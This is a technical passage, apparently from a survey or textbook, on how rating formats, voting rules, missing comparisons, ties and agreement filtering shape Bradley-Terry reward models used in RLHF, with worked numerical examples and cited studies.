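In the formula, changing $\beta$ multiplies every score gap by the same positive number, so the probabilities move towards 50% or away from it, but never across it. A systematic format effect can make most raters prefer A in one format and B in another, which no pair of positive noise levels can reproduce.

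Suppose that 70% of raters prefer A to B on every item in one format, so the gap is always 0.85. In a second format, half the items are unaffected, but on the other half a numbered list in B reduces A's share to 40%. If the scores stay fixed at their values from the first format, the best single noise level for the second predicts the average, 55%, for every item:

$$\beta=\frac{\ln(0.55/0.45)}{0.85}=0.24$$

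| Items in the second format | Raters who prefer A | Prediction with $\beta=0.24$ |
|---|---|---|
| No numbered list | 70% | 55% |
| Numbered list in B | 40% | 55% |

Under the model, raters in the second format would appear much noisier, even if each of them would give the same answer every time. The model's prediction is wrong for both kinds of item, and adding raters would only make the estimate of 0.24 more precise. A team that trusted the estimate might also give less weight to the whole format, including the half of its items that had no problem.

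A better model gives the second format its own term for the feature involved. With $x_i=1$ when B has a numbered list and 0 otherwise, the log odds of preferring A become

$$\beta_f(r_A-r_B)+\gamma_f x_i$$

Setting $\beta=1$ in both formats, $\gamma=0$ in the first and $\gamma=-1.25$ in the second reproduces every percentage in the example. The team has to suspect that lists matter before it can add such a term, and raters have to judge comparable items in both formats. Even then, the team can estimate only the difference between the two formats' list effects. With suitably adjusted scores, a list effect of $+1.25$ in the first format and none in the second would produce exactly the same percentages.

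## What voting theory says about ratings, rankings and pairwise choices

The format effects in the previous sections arise because people answer differently when the question changes. Two formats can also favour different responses even when nobody changes their opinion or makes a mistake. *Social choice theory*, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a group decision, explains how.

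### Three ballots and two winners

Suppose 100 people judge two responses, A and B, on a scale from 1 to 7. Sixty of them think A deserves a 6 and B a 5. The other forty think A deserves a 1 and B a 7. Everyone answers every question in line with these opinions.

| Ballot | A | B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise choice | 60 votes | 40 votes | A |
| Mean rating | 4.0 | 5.8 | B |
| Approval of anything rated 5 or above | 60 approvals | 100 approvals | B |

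A pairwise choice records only which response a person prefers, so a one-point preference for A counts as much as a six-point preference for B. The mean rating takes the size of each preference into account. An approval ballot records which responses a person finds good enough, so the result depends on the cut-off. If people approved only responses they rated 6 or above, A would win by 60 to 40.

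The format-by-item term in the measurement model is zero here, because each person's strength of preference is the same whatever the ballot. The winners differ because the ballots record different information and the team adds it up differently. A team that has the ratings can check this by converting each person's ratings into a choice, which again gives 60 to 40 for A, but the ratings can't be recovered from the choices alone.

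Suppose 60% of raters choose response A over response B, but B's average rating is 1.8 points higher. A Bradley-Terry model trained on the choices would score A higher by $\ln(0.6/0.4)=0.41$, and a regression model trained on the ratings would score B higher by 1.8. Each model would fit its own data correctly, so adding raters with the same mix of opinions would not remove the disagreement. A company should pick A if it wants the response most people prefer, and B if it wants the highest average satisfaction.

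### What a Bradley-Terry score adds up

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that when people with different preferences supply the choices, a Bradley-Terry model's fitted scores rank responses by their *Borda count*. This 18th-century voting rule ranks each candidate by its average share of the vote against the others. With three or more responses, the model therefore doesn't always follow the majority.

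The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a model free to give any response any score. Under these conditions, the wins that the best-fitting model predicts for each response add up to the wins it actually had:

$$\sum_{b\neq a}\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_a-r_b)}}=\sum_{b\neq a}P(a\succ b)$$

Here $P(a\succ b)$ is the share of people who choose $a$ over $b$. The left side increases with a response's score, so the scores must put responses in the same order as the total wins on the right.

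*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with five people and three colours. Two people rank the colours red, green, blue, and the other three rank them blue, red, green. Red wins seven of the individual comparisons, blue six and green two, so red has the highest Borda count even though three of the five people rank blue first.

Fitting a Bradley-Terry model to these choices gives scores of 0.31 for red, 0 for blue and −1.24 for green. It gets the contest between red and blue backwards:

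| Pair | Actual share | Bradley-Terry prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Red over green | 100% | 82% |
| Red over blue | 40% | 58% |
| Blue over green | 60% | 78% |

Red gains because everyone prefers it to green. If the team dropped green, which nobody ranks first, the fitted model would put blue ahead. Red also wins because nobody ranks it last. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey, describes this as favouring broad acceptability over deep support.

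Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda count also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. If the three who like blue best claimed to prefer green to red, the totals would be six for blue, five for green and four for red. Their false answers would be consistent, so repeating the questions wouldn't expose them.

### When choices and average ratings agree

The Borda count of a response equals its average percentile, which is the share of responses that a person likes less, counting ties as half, averaged over people. A person's top response gets the same percentile whether they love it or only slightly prefer it to the rest, so strong feelings count for less than they would in an average rating.

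Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the difference with a hypothetical chatbot for college applicants. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The few who need the grant benefit greatly from hearing about it. A chatbot trained on choices would leave the grant out, whereas one trained using a regression model fitted to accurate utilities would include it.

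The two methods produce the same order if people's departures from the average opinion are independent and follow the same distribution for every response, and that distribution meets mild conditions. The distributions differ in the three-ballot example, where opinions of A range from 1 to 6 and opinions of B only from 5 to 7.

A team can't tell from choices alone which situation it is in. If the forty people who prefer B had given A a 4 and B a 5, the choices would still split 60 to 40, but A would have the higher mean rating, 5.2 against 5.0. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method that uses only anonymous choices can always rank the options correctly by average utility, even with unlimited data.

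### How much welfare choices can lose

Social choice theorists use *distortion* to measure how much average utility can be lost because of this missing information. They divide the highest average utility of any option by the average utility of the option the voting rule selects, and take the worst case over all possible populations. In the three-ballot example, if the 1-to-7 ratings are rescaled to utilities from 0 to 1, B averages 0.8 and A averages 0.5, so choosing A gives a ratio of 1.6 for that population.

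Distortion can be far higher in the worst case. Suppose 51 people slightly prefer A to B but get almost no value from either, while 49 people think B is perfect and A is worthless. If everyone always chooses their favourite, A wins with an average utility close to zero. Borda count therefore has infinite distortion in the classical theory.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, obtain much better guarantees by assuming that choices are noisy. Each person has their own utilities between 0 and 1 and chooses according to a Bradley-Terry model with the noise level $\beta$ from the previous section, where a higher $\beta$ means more reliable choices. People with slight preferences then often choose the other response, so the vote shares reveal something about strength of feeling. If each person makes one comparison and there are many responses, no method can guarantee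 a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

Borda count's distortion is at most the square of this number. For a few values of $\beta$:

| $\beta$ | Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper limit for Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
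| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The second row means that, for some population, the best response may have 1.31 times the average utility that even the best method achieves.

The argument for the lower limit uses a population whose choices are uninformative. When $\beta=5$, this can happen if about 20% of people value response A at 1 and everything else at 0, while the other 80% value A at 0 and everything else at 0.1. The minority chooses A over any rival 99.3% of the time, and the majority chooses the rival 62% of the time, so A wins exactly half its comparisons. Every other pair also splits evenly. Accurate ratings would reveal that A has an average utility of 0.20 and every other response 0.08, but no method can pick out A from these choices.

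The limits rise with $\beta$, so in the worst case more reliable raters give a team less information. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) explain in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* that as choices follow people's utilities more closely, they reveal less about how strongly people feel. Recruiting careless raters would not help, because clicking the wrong button is equally likely whether a preference is strong or weak, so these errors carry no information about strength. Asking the same person about a pair many times would recover that information, because how often their answers vary depends on the gap in utility.

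RLHF's penalty for moving the policy far from its starting point creates a further problem. Gölz and colleagues find that, even when measured against the best policy within the same distance, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with $\beta$, and can be unbounded for some ways of sampling the pairs. The penalty can put the highest-scoring response out of reach, so the policy must choose between responses that the Bradley-Terry model fitted badly.

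An alternative called *Nash learning from human feedback* looks for a mix of responses that no other permitted mix beats in more than half of comparisons. It doesn't give responses scores. Gölz and colleagues prove that the method achieves the lowest possible distortion, with or without the penalty.

These are worst cases, and real losses may be much smaller. Brodkey and colleagues used people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one choice per person, then used other people's ratings to measure the resulting welfare. With Nash learning, distortion in the worst-off group averaged 1.28. A method that could serve different coffees to different groups reduced it to 1.08. Because a formula generated the choices from the ratings, the experiment isolates the welfare lost by ignoring how strongly people prefer one coffee to another and excludes any change in their answers between formats.

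### Rules that a fair method should obey

Distortion treats average utility as the goal. Another approach is to list properties, or *axioms*, that any reasonable method should have. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, test reward models against two of them:

- **Pareto optimality:** if everyone prefers A to B, A must rank above B.
- **Pairwise majority consistency:** if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, the method must return that ranking.

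In the colour example, the Bradley-Terry model violates the second axiom because it puts red first, even though majorities prefer blue to red, red to green and blue to green. The model satisfies the first axiom as long as it can give each response any score.

Real reward models can't do that, since they have to score responses that weren't in their training data. Ge and colleagues therefore study models whose score is a weighted sum of a response's features. They prove that fitting these models with the Bradley-Terry loss, or any other loss in a broad family of convex functions, violates both axioms.

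It may seem impossible for a model to reject a unanimous preference, but a simple example shows how it can happen. Suppose 60% of raters value each extra point of detail at 2 and each extra point of warmth at −1, and the other 40% have the opposite tastes. They all judge these pairs:

| Number of pairs | Difference between the responses | Raters who prefer the response with more |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 points of detail | 60% |
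| 10 | 1 point of warmth | 40% |
| 1 | 1 point of each (A has more) | 100% |

The best-fitting Bradley-Terry model gives a point of detail a weight of only 0.043, because just 60% of raters prefer a response with ten extra points. It gives warmth a weight of −0.186. With these weights, response A scores 0.14 below its rival, although every rater prefers A. The model gets this pair wrong because the same weights also have to fit twenty other pairs.

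In Ge and colleagues' proof, every rater ranks every response, so the result doesn't depend on some pairs having more data than others. The proof assumes fixed features. Developers who retrain the whole language model also change the features, which leaves more room to fit unanimous pairs but doesn't guarantee that the model will fit them.

Ge and colleagues propose a rule that satisfies both axioms. It builds on the *Copeland rule*, which ranks candidates by how many rivals they beat in majority votes, and also requires the ranking to respect unanimous preferences. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents an algorithm that violates the axioms less often than the usual fitting, but leaves efficient computation with many responses an open question.

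### The defence from one label per comparison

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, ask why RLHF works well if it breaks such basic rules. They argue that the criticism assumes several people judge each pair, whereas developers usually pay for only one judgment. Every vote share is then 0% or 100%, and a response's Borda count is just the number of rivals it beat, so a response that beat all the others must come first. They prove that Bradley-Terry fitting on such data satisfies pairwise majority consistency and finds the *Condorcet winner*, a response that beats every other, whenever one exists.

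But the proof applies to the labels, and when each pair has only one label, the "majority" is one person's choice. Suppose a team picks a different person at random from the colour example to label each of the three pairs. Red always beats green, and blue has a 60% chance of beating red and a 60% chance of beating green.

| Labels collected | Probability | Fitted result |
|---|---|---|
| Blue beats red and green | 36% | Blue first |
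| Red beats blue | 40% | Red first |
| Blue beats red, green beats blue | 24% | Three-way tie |

The fitted model agrees with the labels in the first two rows, as the theorem implies. But blue, the Condorcet winner in the population, comes first only 36% of the time. If one person labelled all three pairs, it would come first 60% of the time.

The defence is also weaker for a reward model that learns from many prompts. Because the model can't give each response its own score, single labels on thousands of similar pairs work much like thousands of labels on one pair. This brings back vote shares between 0% and 100%, and with them the conflict between Borda count and the majority. The assumption of one label per pair is also false for datasets with several judgments per pair, such as Wang and colleagues'.

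Xiao and colleagues call RLHF's agreement with these axioms "largely incidental" and attribute it to labelling costs. For data with several labels per pair, they recommend taking a majority vote on each pair before fitting, which turns the method into the Copeland rule. That rule puts blue first in the colour example. It also treats a 51% majority the same as a 99% one, so it discards even more information about strength of preference.

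Sometimes no ranking can agree with every majority preference. If a third of people rank three responses in the order A, B, C, a third in the order B, C, A and a third in the order C, A, B, then two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C and two-thirds prefer C to A. Any set of scores must contradict at least one of these majorities, even though every individual is consistent.

### The same voters with different ballots

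These examples are made up, but researchers have compared ballots in real and simulated elections. *Comparing Voting Methods* (Igersheim, Durand and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey from before the 2016 US presidential election, in which more than 2,000 participants voted under several rules on a list of either four candidates or nine. Ordinary single-choice voting and instant runoff, which uses rankings, elected Hillary Clinton. Approval voting and numerical ratings could have elected Bernie Sanders, who also came first by standard measures of the participants' preferences. Sanders was only on the longer list, so this result depends on which candidates were included as well as on the type of ballot.

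*Who's Favored by Evaluative Voting?* reports a similar pattern among 2,340 French voters in 2012. France's official two-round system favoured candidates who aroused strong feelings, while ballots that let people grade every candidate favoured those with broad support. The study attributes part of this difference to tactical voting in the official system, so the difference is not entirely due to what each ballot records.

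*Participatory budgeting*, in which residents vote on how to spend public money, provides more detailed evidence. In *Rank, Pack, or Approve*, Gelauff and Goel (2024) analysed elections in which the same person cast an official ballot and then a second one for research. Approval ballots let voters choose up to a fixed number of projects, while "knapsack" ballots let them choose any set that fitted the budget.

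In 13 of 17 elections, voters chose significantly more expensive projects on average with approval ballots. They did the opposite in two. The mean difference was 4.1% of the election's budget. In a third kind of ballot, voters ranked projects, which allowed Gelauff and Goel to separate two possible causes:

| Comparison | What differs | Difference in average project cost |
|---|---|---|
| Real knapsack ballot and one inferred from the same voter's ranking | What voters saw and did | Real ballot lower by 2.0% of the budget |
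| Approval of four projects and knapsack ballot, both inferred from the same ranking | Only the rule | Approval higher by 1.6% of the budget |

The first row is a format effect, because voters made different selections when they could see the budget running out. The difference in the second row, like the one in the three-ballot example, comes entirely from applying different rules to the same opinions, with no change in anyone's answers. The two rows cover different elections, so they don't show what share of the 4.1% each cause explains.

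The choice of rule could also change which projects got funded. Gelauff and Goel applied several rules to the same rankings from 31 elections and compared the resulting budgets using *cosine similarity*, which is 1 when two budgets divide the money in the same proportions. The similarity was 0.76 between budgets based on only first choices and budgets based on each voter's top five.

Voters filled in the second ballot right after the first, so carry-over from the first could hide some of the format effect. *Knapsack Voting for Participatory Budgeting* (2020), which introduced several of these research ballots, also cautions that only some voters agreed to fill them in.

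Fairstein, Benadè and Gal (2023), in *Participatory Budgeting Design for the Real World*, avoided carry-over between formats by giving each person only one. They recruited just over 1,800 people online, about 75 for each combination of six formats and four imaginary elections. The formats included approval, rankings and dividing 100 points among projects.

When the researchers funded the projects with the most support until the money ran out, the results depended heavily on the format. They then tried the *method of equal shares*, which gives each voter an equal part of the budget and funds a project only if its supporters can afford it together. With this rule, the same projects won under almost every format. The effect of the format therefore depends on the rule used to combine the answers, and a study that tests only one rule could miss this.

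Part of that stability may arise because the method of equal shares rarely funded expensive projects. A rule that nearly always picks cheap projects will give similar results for any ballot format. Fairstein and colleagues suspect that the way they converted ballots into utilities is partly responsible for this pattern. Their participants also had no stake in the imaginary cities, unlike the real voters in Gelauff and Goel's data.

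### Can people's ratings be compared?

In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) argue for collecting ratings when a model must trade off quality between prompts, because choices don't record how much better one response is than another. For example, one version of a chatbot might correct a dangerous medical error on one prompt, while another improves the wording on two. The second version wins two comparisons out of three, even if the medical correction matters hundreds of times more. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method using only the direction of choices can always find the best model.

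One study collected over 25,000 judgments in which people said how much they would pay to replace one response with the other. Giving an amount took only 6% to 10% longer than making a plain choice. A model trained on the amounts predicted new amounts with 56% less squared error than one trained on choices. This shows that the amounts weren't just noise, but the winning model had an advantage because the test used the same format as its training data. Bansal and colleagues' experiments showed the same advantage.

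The traditional objection to adding up ratings is that one person's 7 may not mean the same as another's. Whitfill and Slocum largely avoid this objection by treating the data as evidence of a single developer's preference, not as votes from people with different interests. They also divide each person's amounts by that person's standard deviation. For a mixed population, this adjustment can change the winner. If the 100 people in the three-ballot example had rated only those two responses, dividing by the standard deviation would make everyone's gap the same size, and A would win by 60 to 40, as it does with pairwise choices.

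A rater's severity doesn't change the gap between two responses' mean ratings, but it can change the result of an approval vote. If the sixty people who prefer A rated every response one point lower, their rating of B would fall from 5 to 4, below the cut-off, and A would win the approval vote by 60 to 40.

Differences in spread are more serious. B wins on the mean because forty people prefer it by six points each, for a total of 240 points against 60 for A. The people who prefer A may be cautious raters whose one-point gap represents a larger preference, but the result would change only if each of their points were worth more than four of the other group's. A team can calculate this break-even ratio for any pair of responses. With a ratio of four, it has fairly good reason to trust the mean, but with a ratio of 1.1, ordinary differences in scale use could reverse the result.

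Exaggeration is another risk. If the sixty people gave A a 7 and B a 1, A would win on the mean by 4.6 to 3.4. Paid raters have little reason to exaggerate, but users who want to influence a chatbot might. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, even if those preferences are sincere. Numbers are also hard to give. In Fairstein and colleagues' experiment, people who divided points between projects were the least likely to pass a check on how they had just voted.

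Combining pairwise choices still requires an assumption about how much each person's preferences matter relative to other people's. Counting each choice as one vote gives someone who barely prefers A as much influence as someone who finds A useless. There is a good democratic argument for equal influence when people disagree about values, but equal influence is harder to defend when one group would merely like a shorter answer and the other needs the information that answer would leave out.

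## Judgments that were never collected

The voting examples mostly assumed that everyone had judged every response, but real preference datasets have gaps. A company may never ask raters to compare two particular responses, or may ask only one person about each pair. It may also give raters no way to record a tie, or delete conflicting judgments. Any of these gaps can change a reward model's scores, even if every rater is careful and sincere.

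### When comparisons determine the scores

Suppose raters compare response A with B and C with D, but never compare A or B with C or D. Adding 10 to the scores of A and B leaves the Bradley-Terry probability of every judgment unchanged, so the data can't show whether A is better than C.

Comparing A with C may not be enough to fix this. If A wins all five comparisons, the model gives that result a probability of 78% when the gap is 3 and 97% when it is 5. The probability keeps rising as the gap grows, so no finite gap fits best.

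In 1957, the mathematician Lester Ford worked out the exact condition for the fitted scores to be finite, and unique apart from a constant added to all of them. Wu, Junker and Niezink explain in *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) that however the responses are divided into two groups, each group must contain a response that has beaten one from the other group. A team can't guarantee this by choosing pairs well, because the condition also depends on which responses win, as *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) points out. When the condition fails, the graph-based procedure in Butler and Whelan's *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* (2000) can show what can still be determined from the data.

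Even when finite scores exist, some gaps between them are less certain than others. Han, Luo and Xu (2026) prove in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* that the error in a gap depends largely on the *effective resistance* between the two responses, which is the electrical resistance between them if each comparison were an identical resistor. With 100 direct comparisons of two equally good responses, the gap has a standard error of 0.20. If raters instead compare each of them 100 times with an equally good third response, the resistance doubles and the standard error rises to 0.28. With a chain of ten such links, the standard error is 0.63.

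Typical RLHF data fail Ford's condition. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) point out in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that $N$ responses often come with only $N/2$ comparisons, so each response appears once. Chatbot Arena, by contrast, had more than 1.7 million comparisons to score 130 chatbots. A reward model avoids this problem by calculating each response's score from its text. If raters favour numbered lists in thousands of pairs, the model can give a high score to a list that nobody has compared with anything. Its scores therefore depend both on the judgments and on how well such patterns carry over to new responses.

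### Different pairs, different winners

Ford's condition guarantees a unique answer but not a correct one. Recall the cycle from the previous section, in which two-thirds of people prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C and two-thirds prefer C to A. Suppose a team compares only two of the three pairs, with many raters for each:

| Pairs compared | Fitted order | Prediction for the missing pair | Actual share |
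|---|---|---|---|
| A–B and B–C | A, B, C | 80% prefer A to C | 33% |
| B–C and C–A | B, C, A | 80% prefer B to A | 33% |
| C–A and A–B | C, A, B | 80% prefer C to B | 33% |

In the first row, both fitted gaps are $\ln 2=0.69$, so A leads C by 1.39, which implies that raters would prefer A to C 80% of the time. Response A comes first, last or in the middle depending on which pair the team left out. More raters would only make each wrong prediction more precise. If the team compared all three pairs equally often, the scores would tie. The Borda result from the previous section also holds only when a team samples all pairs equally.

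Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk (2017) note in *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* that cycles like this can arise when responses differ in several ways and raters attend to different features in different comparisons. They nevertheless recommend leaving out many pairs. Ten images form 45 pairs, but only nine of those pairs are neighbours in quality. In their simulations with five images, comparing only neighbours gave scores that were about as accurate as those from comparing every pair, and more stable, for the same number of judgments. The simulations assumed a single scale of quality, which rules out cycles. A team can check that assumption by collecting some judgments on the pairs it meant to skip.

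### Comparing answers to different prompts

Reward models usually learn from comparisons between two answers to the same prompt. Bradley-Terry probabilities depend only on the gap between the two scores, so adding the same amount $c(x)$ to every score for prompt $x$ does not change them. For example, scores of 1.2 and 0.4 for two answers about photosynthesis fit the judgments exactly as well as 11.2 and 10.4. No amount of such data can show whether an answer about photosynthesis is better or worse than an answer about taxes.

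Because $c(x)$ adds the same amount to the score of every answer to a prompt, it doesn't change which answer scores highest or which policy is best under the basic RLHF objective. But it can change the result if a team discards every answer that scores below zero, or compares average scores for mathematics and poetry.

*InfAlign* (2024) used a reward model trained on human helpfulness preferences to score 100 responses to each of ten prompts, then compared each response's score with its rank among the 100. The relationship between score and rank varied by prompt, so the same score could indicate an outstanding answer to one prompt and an ordinary answer to another. Some of that variation may reflect real differences in quality, since some prompts get mostly good answers.

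Comparisons across prompts could supply the missing information. A rater would see two prompts, each with one answer, and decide which answer responds better to its own prompt. Sun and colleagues tested this idea with simulated raters. A "golden" reward model scored the responses, and the simulated rater was more likely to pick the higher-scoring one when the gap was large. The researchers trained reward models on 40,000 labels from either same-prompt or cross-prompt comparisons, using six language models and two datasets. Each reward model then chose the best of 500 responses to a new prompt. Those trained on cross-prompt labels chose responses with higher golden scores, even though they were choosing among answers to the same prompt.

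Sun and colleagues attribute the improvement to easier comparisons. Two answers from one language model to the same prompt are often about equally good, so the rater makes many mistakes. In their example with normally distributed quality, the rater labels 67.5% of same-prompt pairs correctly. If average quality varies between prompts as much as quality varies within them, the variance in quality doubles when answers come from different prompts, and the rater labels 72.5% of those pairs correctly.

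A further experiment supports this explanation. When the researchers built same-prompt pairs from the two middle-ranked responses out of ten, the resulting reward models were often useless, and cross-prompt labels helped greatly. Cross-prompt labels added little when the pairs used the best and worst of the ten.

The simulated rater only compared two numbers, so comparing responses to different prompts was no harder for it than comparing responses to the same prompt. A person may find it much harder to compare a poem with tax advice, or may simply pick the more interesting topic. If the golden model was trained only on same-prompt comparisons, the differences between its scores for different prompts were also partly arbitrary. A human study would have to show that people can make cross-prompt judgments reliably before a company could rely on the benefit.

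### One label per pair

Missing raters cause a different problem. Suppose a team has one label for each pair and somehow knows which response most people would prefer. The labels match that preference 70% of the time. At least three explanations fit:

| Explanation | Labels that match | Two raters agree | One rater repeats an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone shares the preference but slips 30% of the time | 70% | 58% | 58% |
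| On each pair, 30% of raters have the opposite lasting taste | 70% | 58% | 100% |
| Everyone is right on 40% of pairs and tosses a coin on the rest | 70% | 70% | 70% |

With one label per pair, the team can't tell noise, taste and difficulty apart. Adding a second rater lets the team separate difficulty from noise and taste, and asking a rater the same question again lets it separate noise from taste. Rater identifiers help a little even without extra labels, because someone who nearly always picks the shorter answer probably likes short answers. But the team must then assume that the pairs are similar enough to compare.

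Adding raters can't always show why raters disagree. In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) study anonymous choices in which raters must pick a winner and toss a coin if they have no preference. An even split could mean that everyone is inconsistent, that half the raters always choose A and half always choose B, or that nobody has a preference. Saravanan and colleagues prove that even unlimited data of this kind reveal only the average preference. If 70% choose A, as many as 60% of the answers could be coin tosses.

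They also prove that a tie option reveals how common such answers are, and that repeated questions reveal how much lasting disagreement there is. With $\tau$ for the variance between raters in their average answer, where A counts as 1 and B as −1,

$$D_{\text{different}}-D_{\text{same}}=\frac{\tau}{2}$$

Here $D_{\text{different}}$ is how often two raters disagree and $D_{\text{same}}$ is how often one rater disagrees with themselves. The raters with fixed tastes in the opening section disagreed with each other 27% of the time but never with themselves, so $\tau$ is 0.54. The inconsistent raters in that section disagreed with themselves as often as with each other, so $\tau$ is zero. Saravanan and colleagues tested their methods only on synthetic data built to match the theory.

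### Missing groups of raters

A company that hires only crowd workers has no record of what experts would have chosen. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compared the two groups in MultiPref, where two crowd workers and two experts judged each of 10,461 pairs. Both groups were internally unanimous on 2,885 pairs, and they picked opposite winners on 9.2% of those. Most datasets don't allow this check. In PRISM, for instance, each conversation has only one participant, so no two people rate the same item.

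The 9.2% doesn't show that experts and crowd workers have different tastes. Suppose all four people share a preference and each errs 20% of the time, as in one reading of the three-day repeats. Ignoring ties, a group of two is unanimously right on 64% of pairs and unanimously wrong on 4%. The share of opposite winners among pairs where both groups are unanimous is then

$$\frac{2\times0.64\times0.04}{(0.64+0.04)^2}=11\%$$

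Noise alone could therefore produce more reversals than Jha found. A fairer test would compare the reversal rate between experts and crowd workers with the rate between two groups of experts. This test would require at least four experts per pair.

A missing judgment can also look like a disagreement. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026) links a substantial part of the apparent disagreement in one dataset to a single annotator who labelled few of the items. The researchers couldn't separate the effect of the missing labels from the effect of which items that annotator labelled.

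### Counting ties

Suppose 100 people compare A with B, and 40 choose A, 20 choose B and 40 call a tie. A team that drops the ties gets a log-odds gap of $\ln(40/20)=0.69$, while a team that counts each tie as half a vote for each response gets $\ln(60/40)=0.41$ from the same judgments.

A model can also treat ties as an outcome of their own. The Rao-Kupper model, published in 1967, assumes that raters call a tie when the difference they perceive is too small:

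$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+\theta e^{r_B}}\qquad P(B\succ A)=\frac{e^{r_B}}{e^{r_B}+\theta e^{r_A}}$$

The remaining probability goes to ties. When $\theta=1$ there are no ties and the model reduces to Bradley-Terry, while a larger $\theta$ makes ties more common. Fitting the example's 40, 20 and 40 exactly requires $\theta=2.45$ and a gap of 0.49. Roger Davidson's rival model from 1970 gives a gap of 0.69 for this pair, because it makes the ratio of wins depend only on the gap. Data from one pair can't show which tie model is right.

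Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, argue that companies should offer a tie option. They prove that if raters follow the Rao-Kupper model but must toss a coin whenever they would have called a tie, a Bradley-Terry model underestimates the gap. Here it would find 0.41 instead of 0.49. Guo, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *TODO*, make a related argument about methods that train the policy on preferences without a separate reward model. When two tied responses already have equal scores, ordinary training still pushes the scores apart, but training with a Rao-Kupper model does not. Their models predicted preferences better than ordinary ones did, but the ties came from GPT-4's ratings. Liu and colleagues also used AI models to label ties, and they call the lack of human data their main limitation.

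Others recommend forced choices, which Wang and colleagues used to discourage noncommittal answers. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk simulated raters who call a tie when they perceive little difference, then counted each tie as half a vote for each item. The estimates became more precise but were consistently too small, and this error canceled the benefit. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk acknowledge that a tie model might remove the error, but it would need extra data, such as judgments of two identical items.

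These arguments seem to conflict, since each side reports that the other's method underestimates the gap. The disagreement depends on what people do when they can't call a tie. Liu and colleagues assume they choose at random, in which case a forced choice gives the same result on average as splitting the tied votes evenly. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk's simulated raters still pick the better item more often than not. If the 40 people who called a tie favoured A by two to one, like everyone else, a forced choice would produce about 67 votes to 33 and a gap of 0.69.

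A team could find out by asking everyone to choose a response and then asking whether the responses were about equal. If people who answer yes still tend to choose the same response as everyone else, the forced choice contains information. The team would also have a record of the ties.

The instructions also affect the gap. If B were shorter and all 40 followed Wang and colleagues' rule of picking the shorter of two equal responses, B would win 60 to 40 and the gap would be −0.41.

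Another argument against ties is that people use them very differently. Among the art experts in Zhao and colleagues' study, those who called more ties agreed less with the consensus. The researchers take this as a sign that too many ties hide real differences in quality. The evidence is weak because there were only 15 experts. A person who calls many ties will also disagree with a consensus that usually names a winner, even if those ties are honest.

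A dataset also shouldn't record every refusal to choose as a tie. Wang and colleagues had a separate option for when both responses were so bad that picking a winner was pointless. In GoEmotions, a dataset of texts labelled with emotions, annotators could mark a text as very unclear, and did so in 3,411 of 211,225 records. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* treats this answer as a statement that the annotator couldn't judge, distinct from a negative judgment or a missing one.

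### Deleting disagreement

Teams also remove judgments after collecting them, as Wang and colleagues did when they raised the kappa of HelpSteer2-Preference from 0.489 to 0.878. They first kept the three most similar judgments of each pair, then dropped the 10% of tasks in which those three still differed by more than two points on a scale from −3 to 3. For example, they would drop a task with judgments of −3, −1, 2 and 3, because the three most similar, −1, 2 and 3, span four points. These two steps raised kappa to 0.843. They then excluded the 22% of samples whose average rounded to zero, such as −1, −1 and 1, which left 7,118 pairs.

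The same procedure would produce excellent agreement from pure noise. For the coin-tossing annotators in the section on ratings and pairwise choices, raw kappa is about zero. With three annotators, the filter removes the three-quarters of pairs on which they split two to one. They agree unanimously on the remaining pairs, so kappa is 1. With five annotators, kappa reaches 1 without removing any pairs.

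Kappa after filtering therefore can't show that the raters are good. Kappa can also rise when a study leaves out close comparisons in advance. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) reports much higher agreement when the same analysis covered three clearly different AI systems instead of six, several of which were similar in quality.

Filtering can still improve the labels if the disagreement comes from noise. When three raters share a preference and each reports it correctly 80% of the time, a majority vote is right on 90% of pairs. On the 52% of pairs where all three agree, the label is right 98% of the time.

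If the disagreement comes from taste, filtering distorts the data. Suppose 70% of people prefer A and 30% prefer B. Three random raters all choose A with probability $0.7^3=34.3\%$ and all choose B with probability $0.3^3=2.7\%$. Among similar pairs that survive the filter, 93% of labels favour A, and the fitted gap is

$$\ln\frac{0.7^3}{0.3^3}=3\ln\frac{0.7}{0.3}=2.54$$

That is three times the true gap of 0.85. Keeping only the pairs on which $k$ raters agree multiplies the gap by $k$. Such a filter removes the kind of disagreements over length and formatting that Zhang and colleagues catalogued, so a reward model trained on the remaining pairs would greatly overestimate how one-sided those preferences are.

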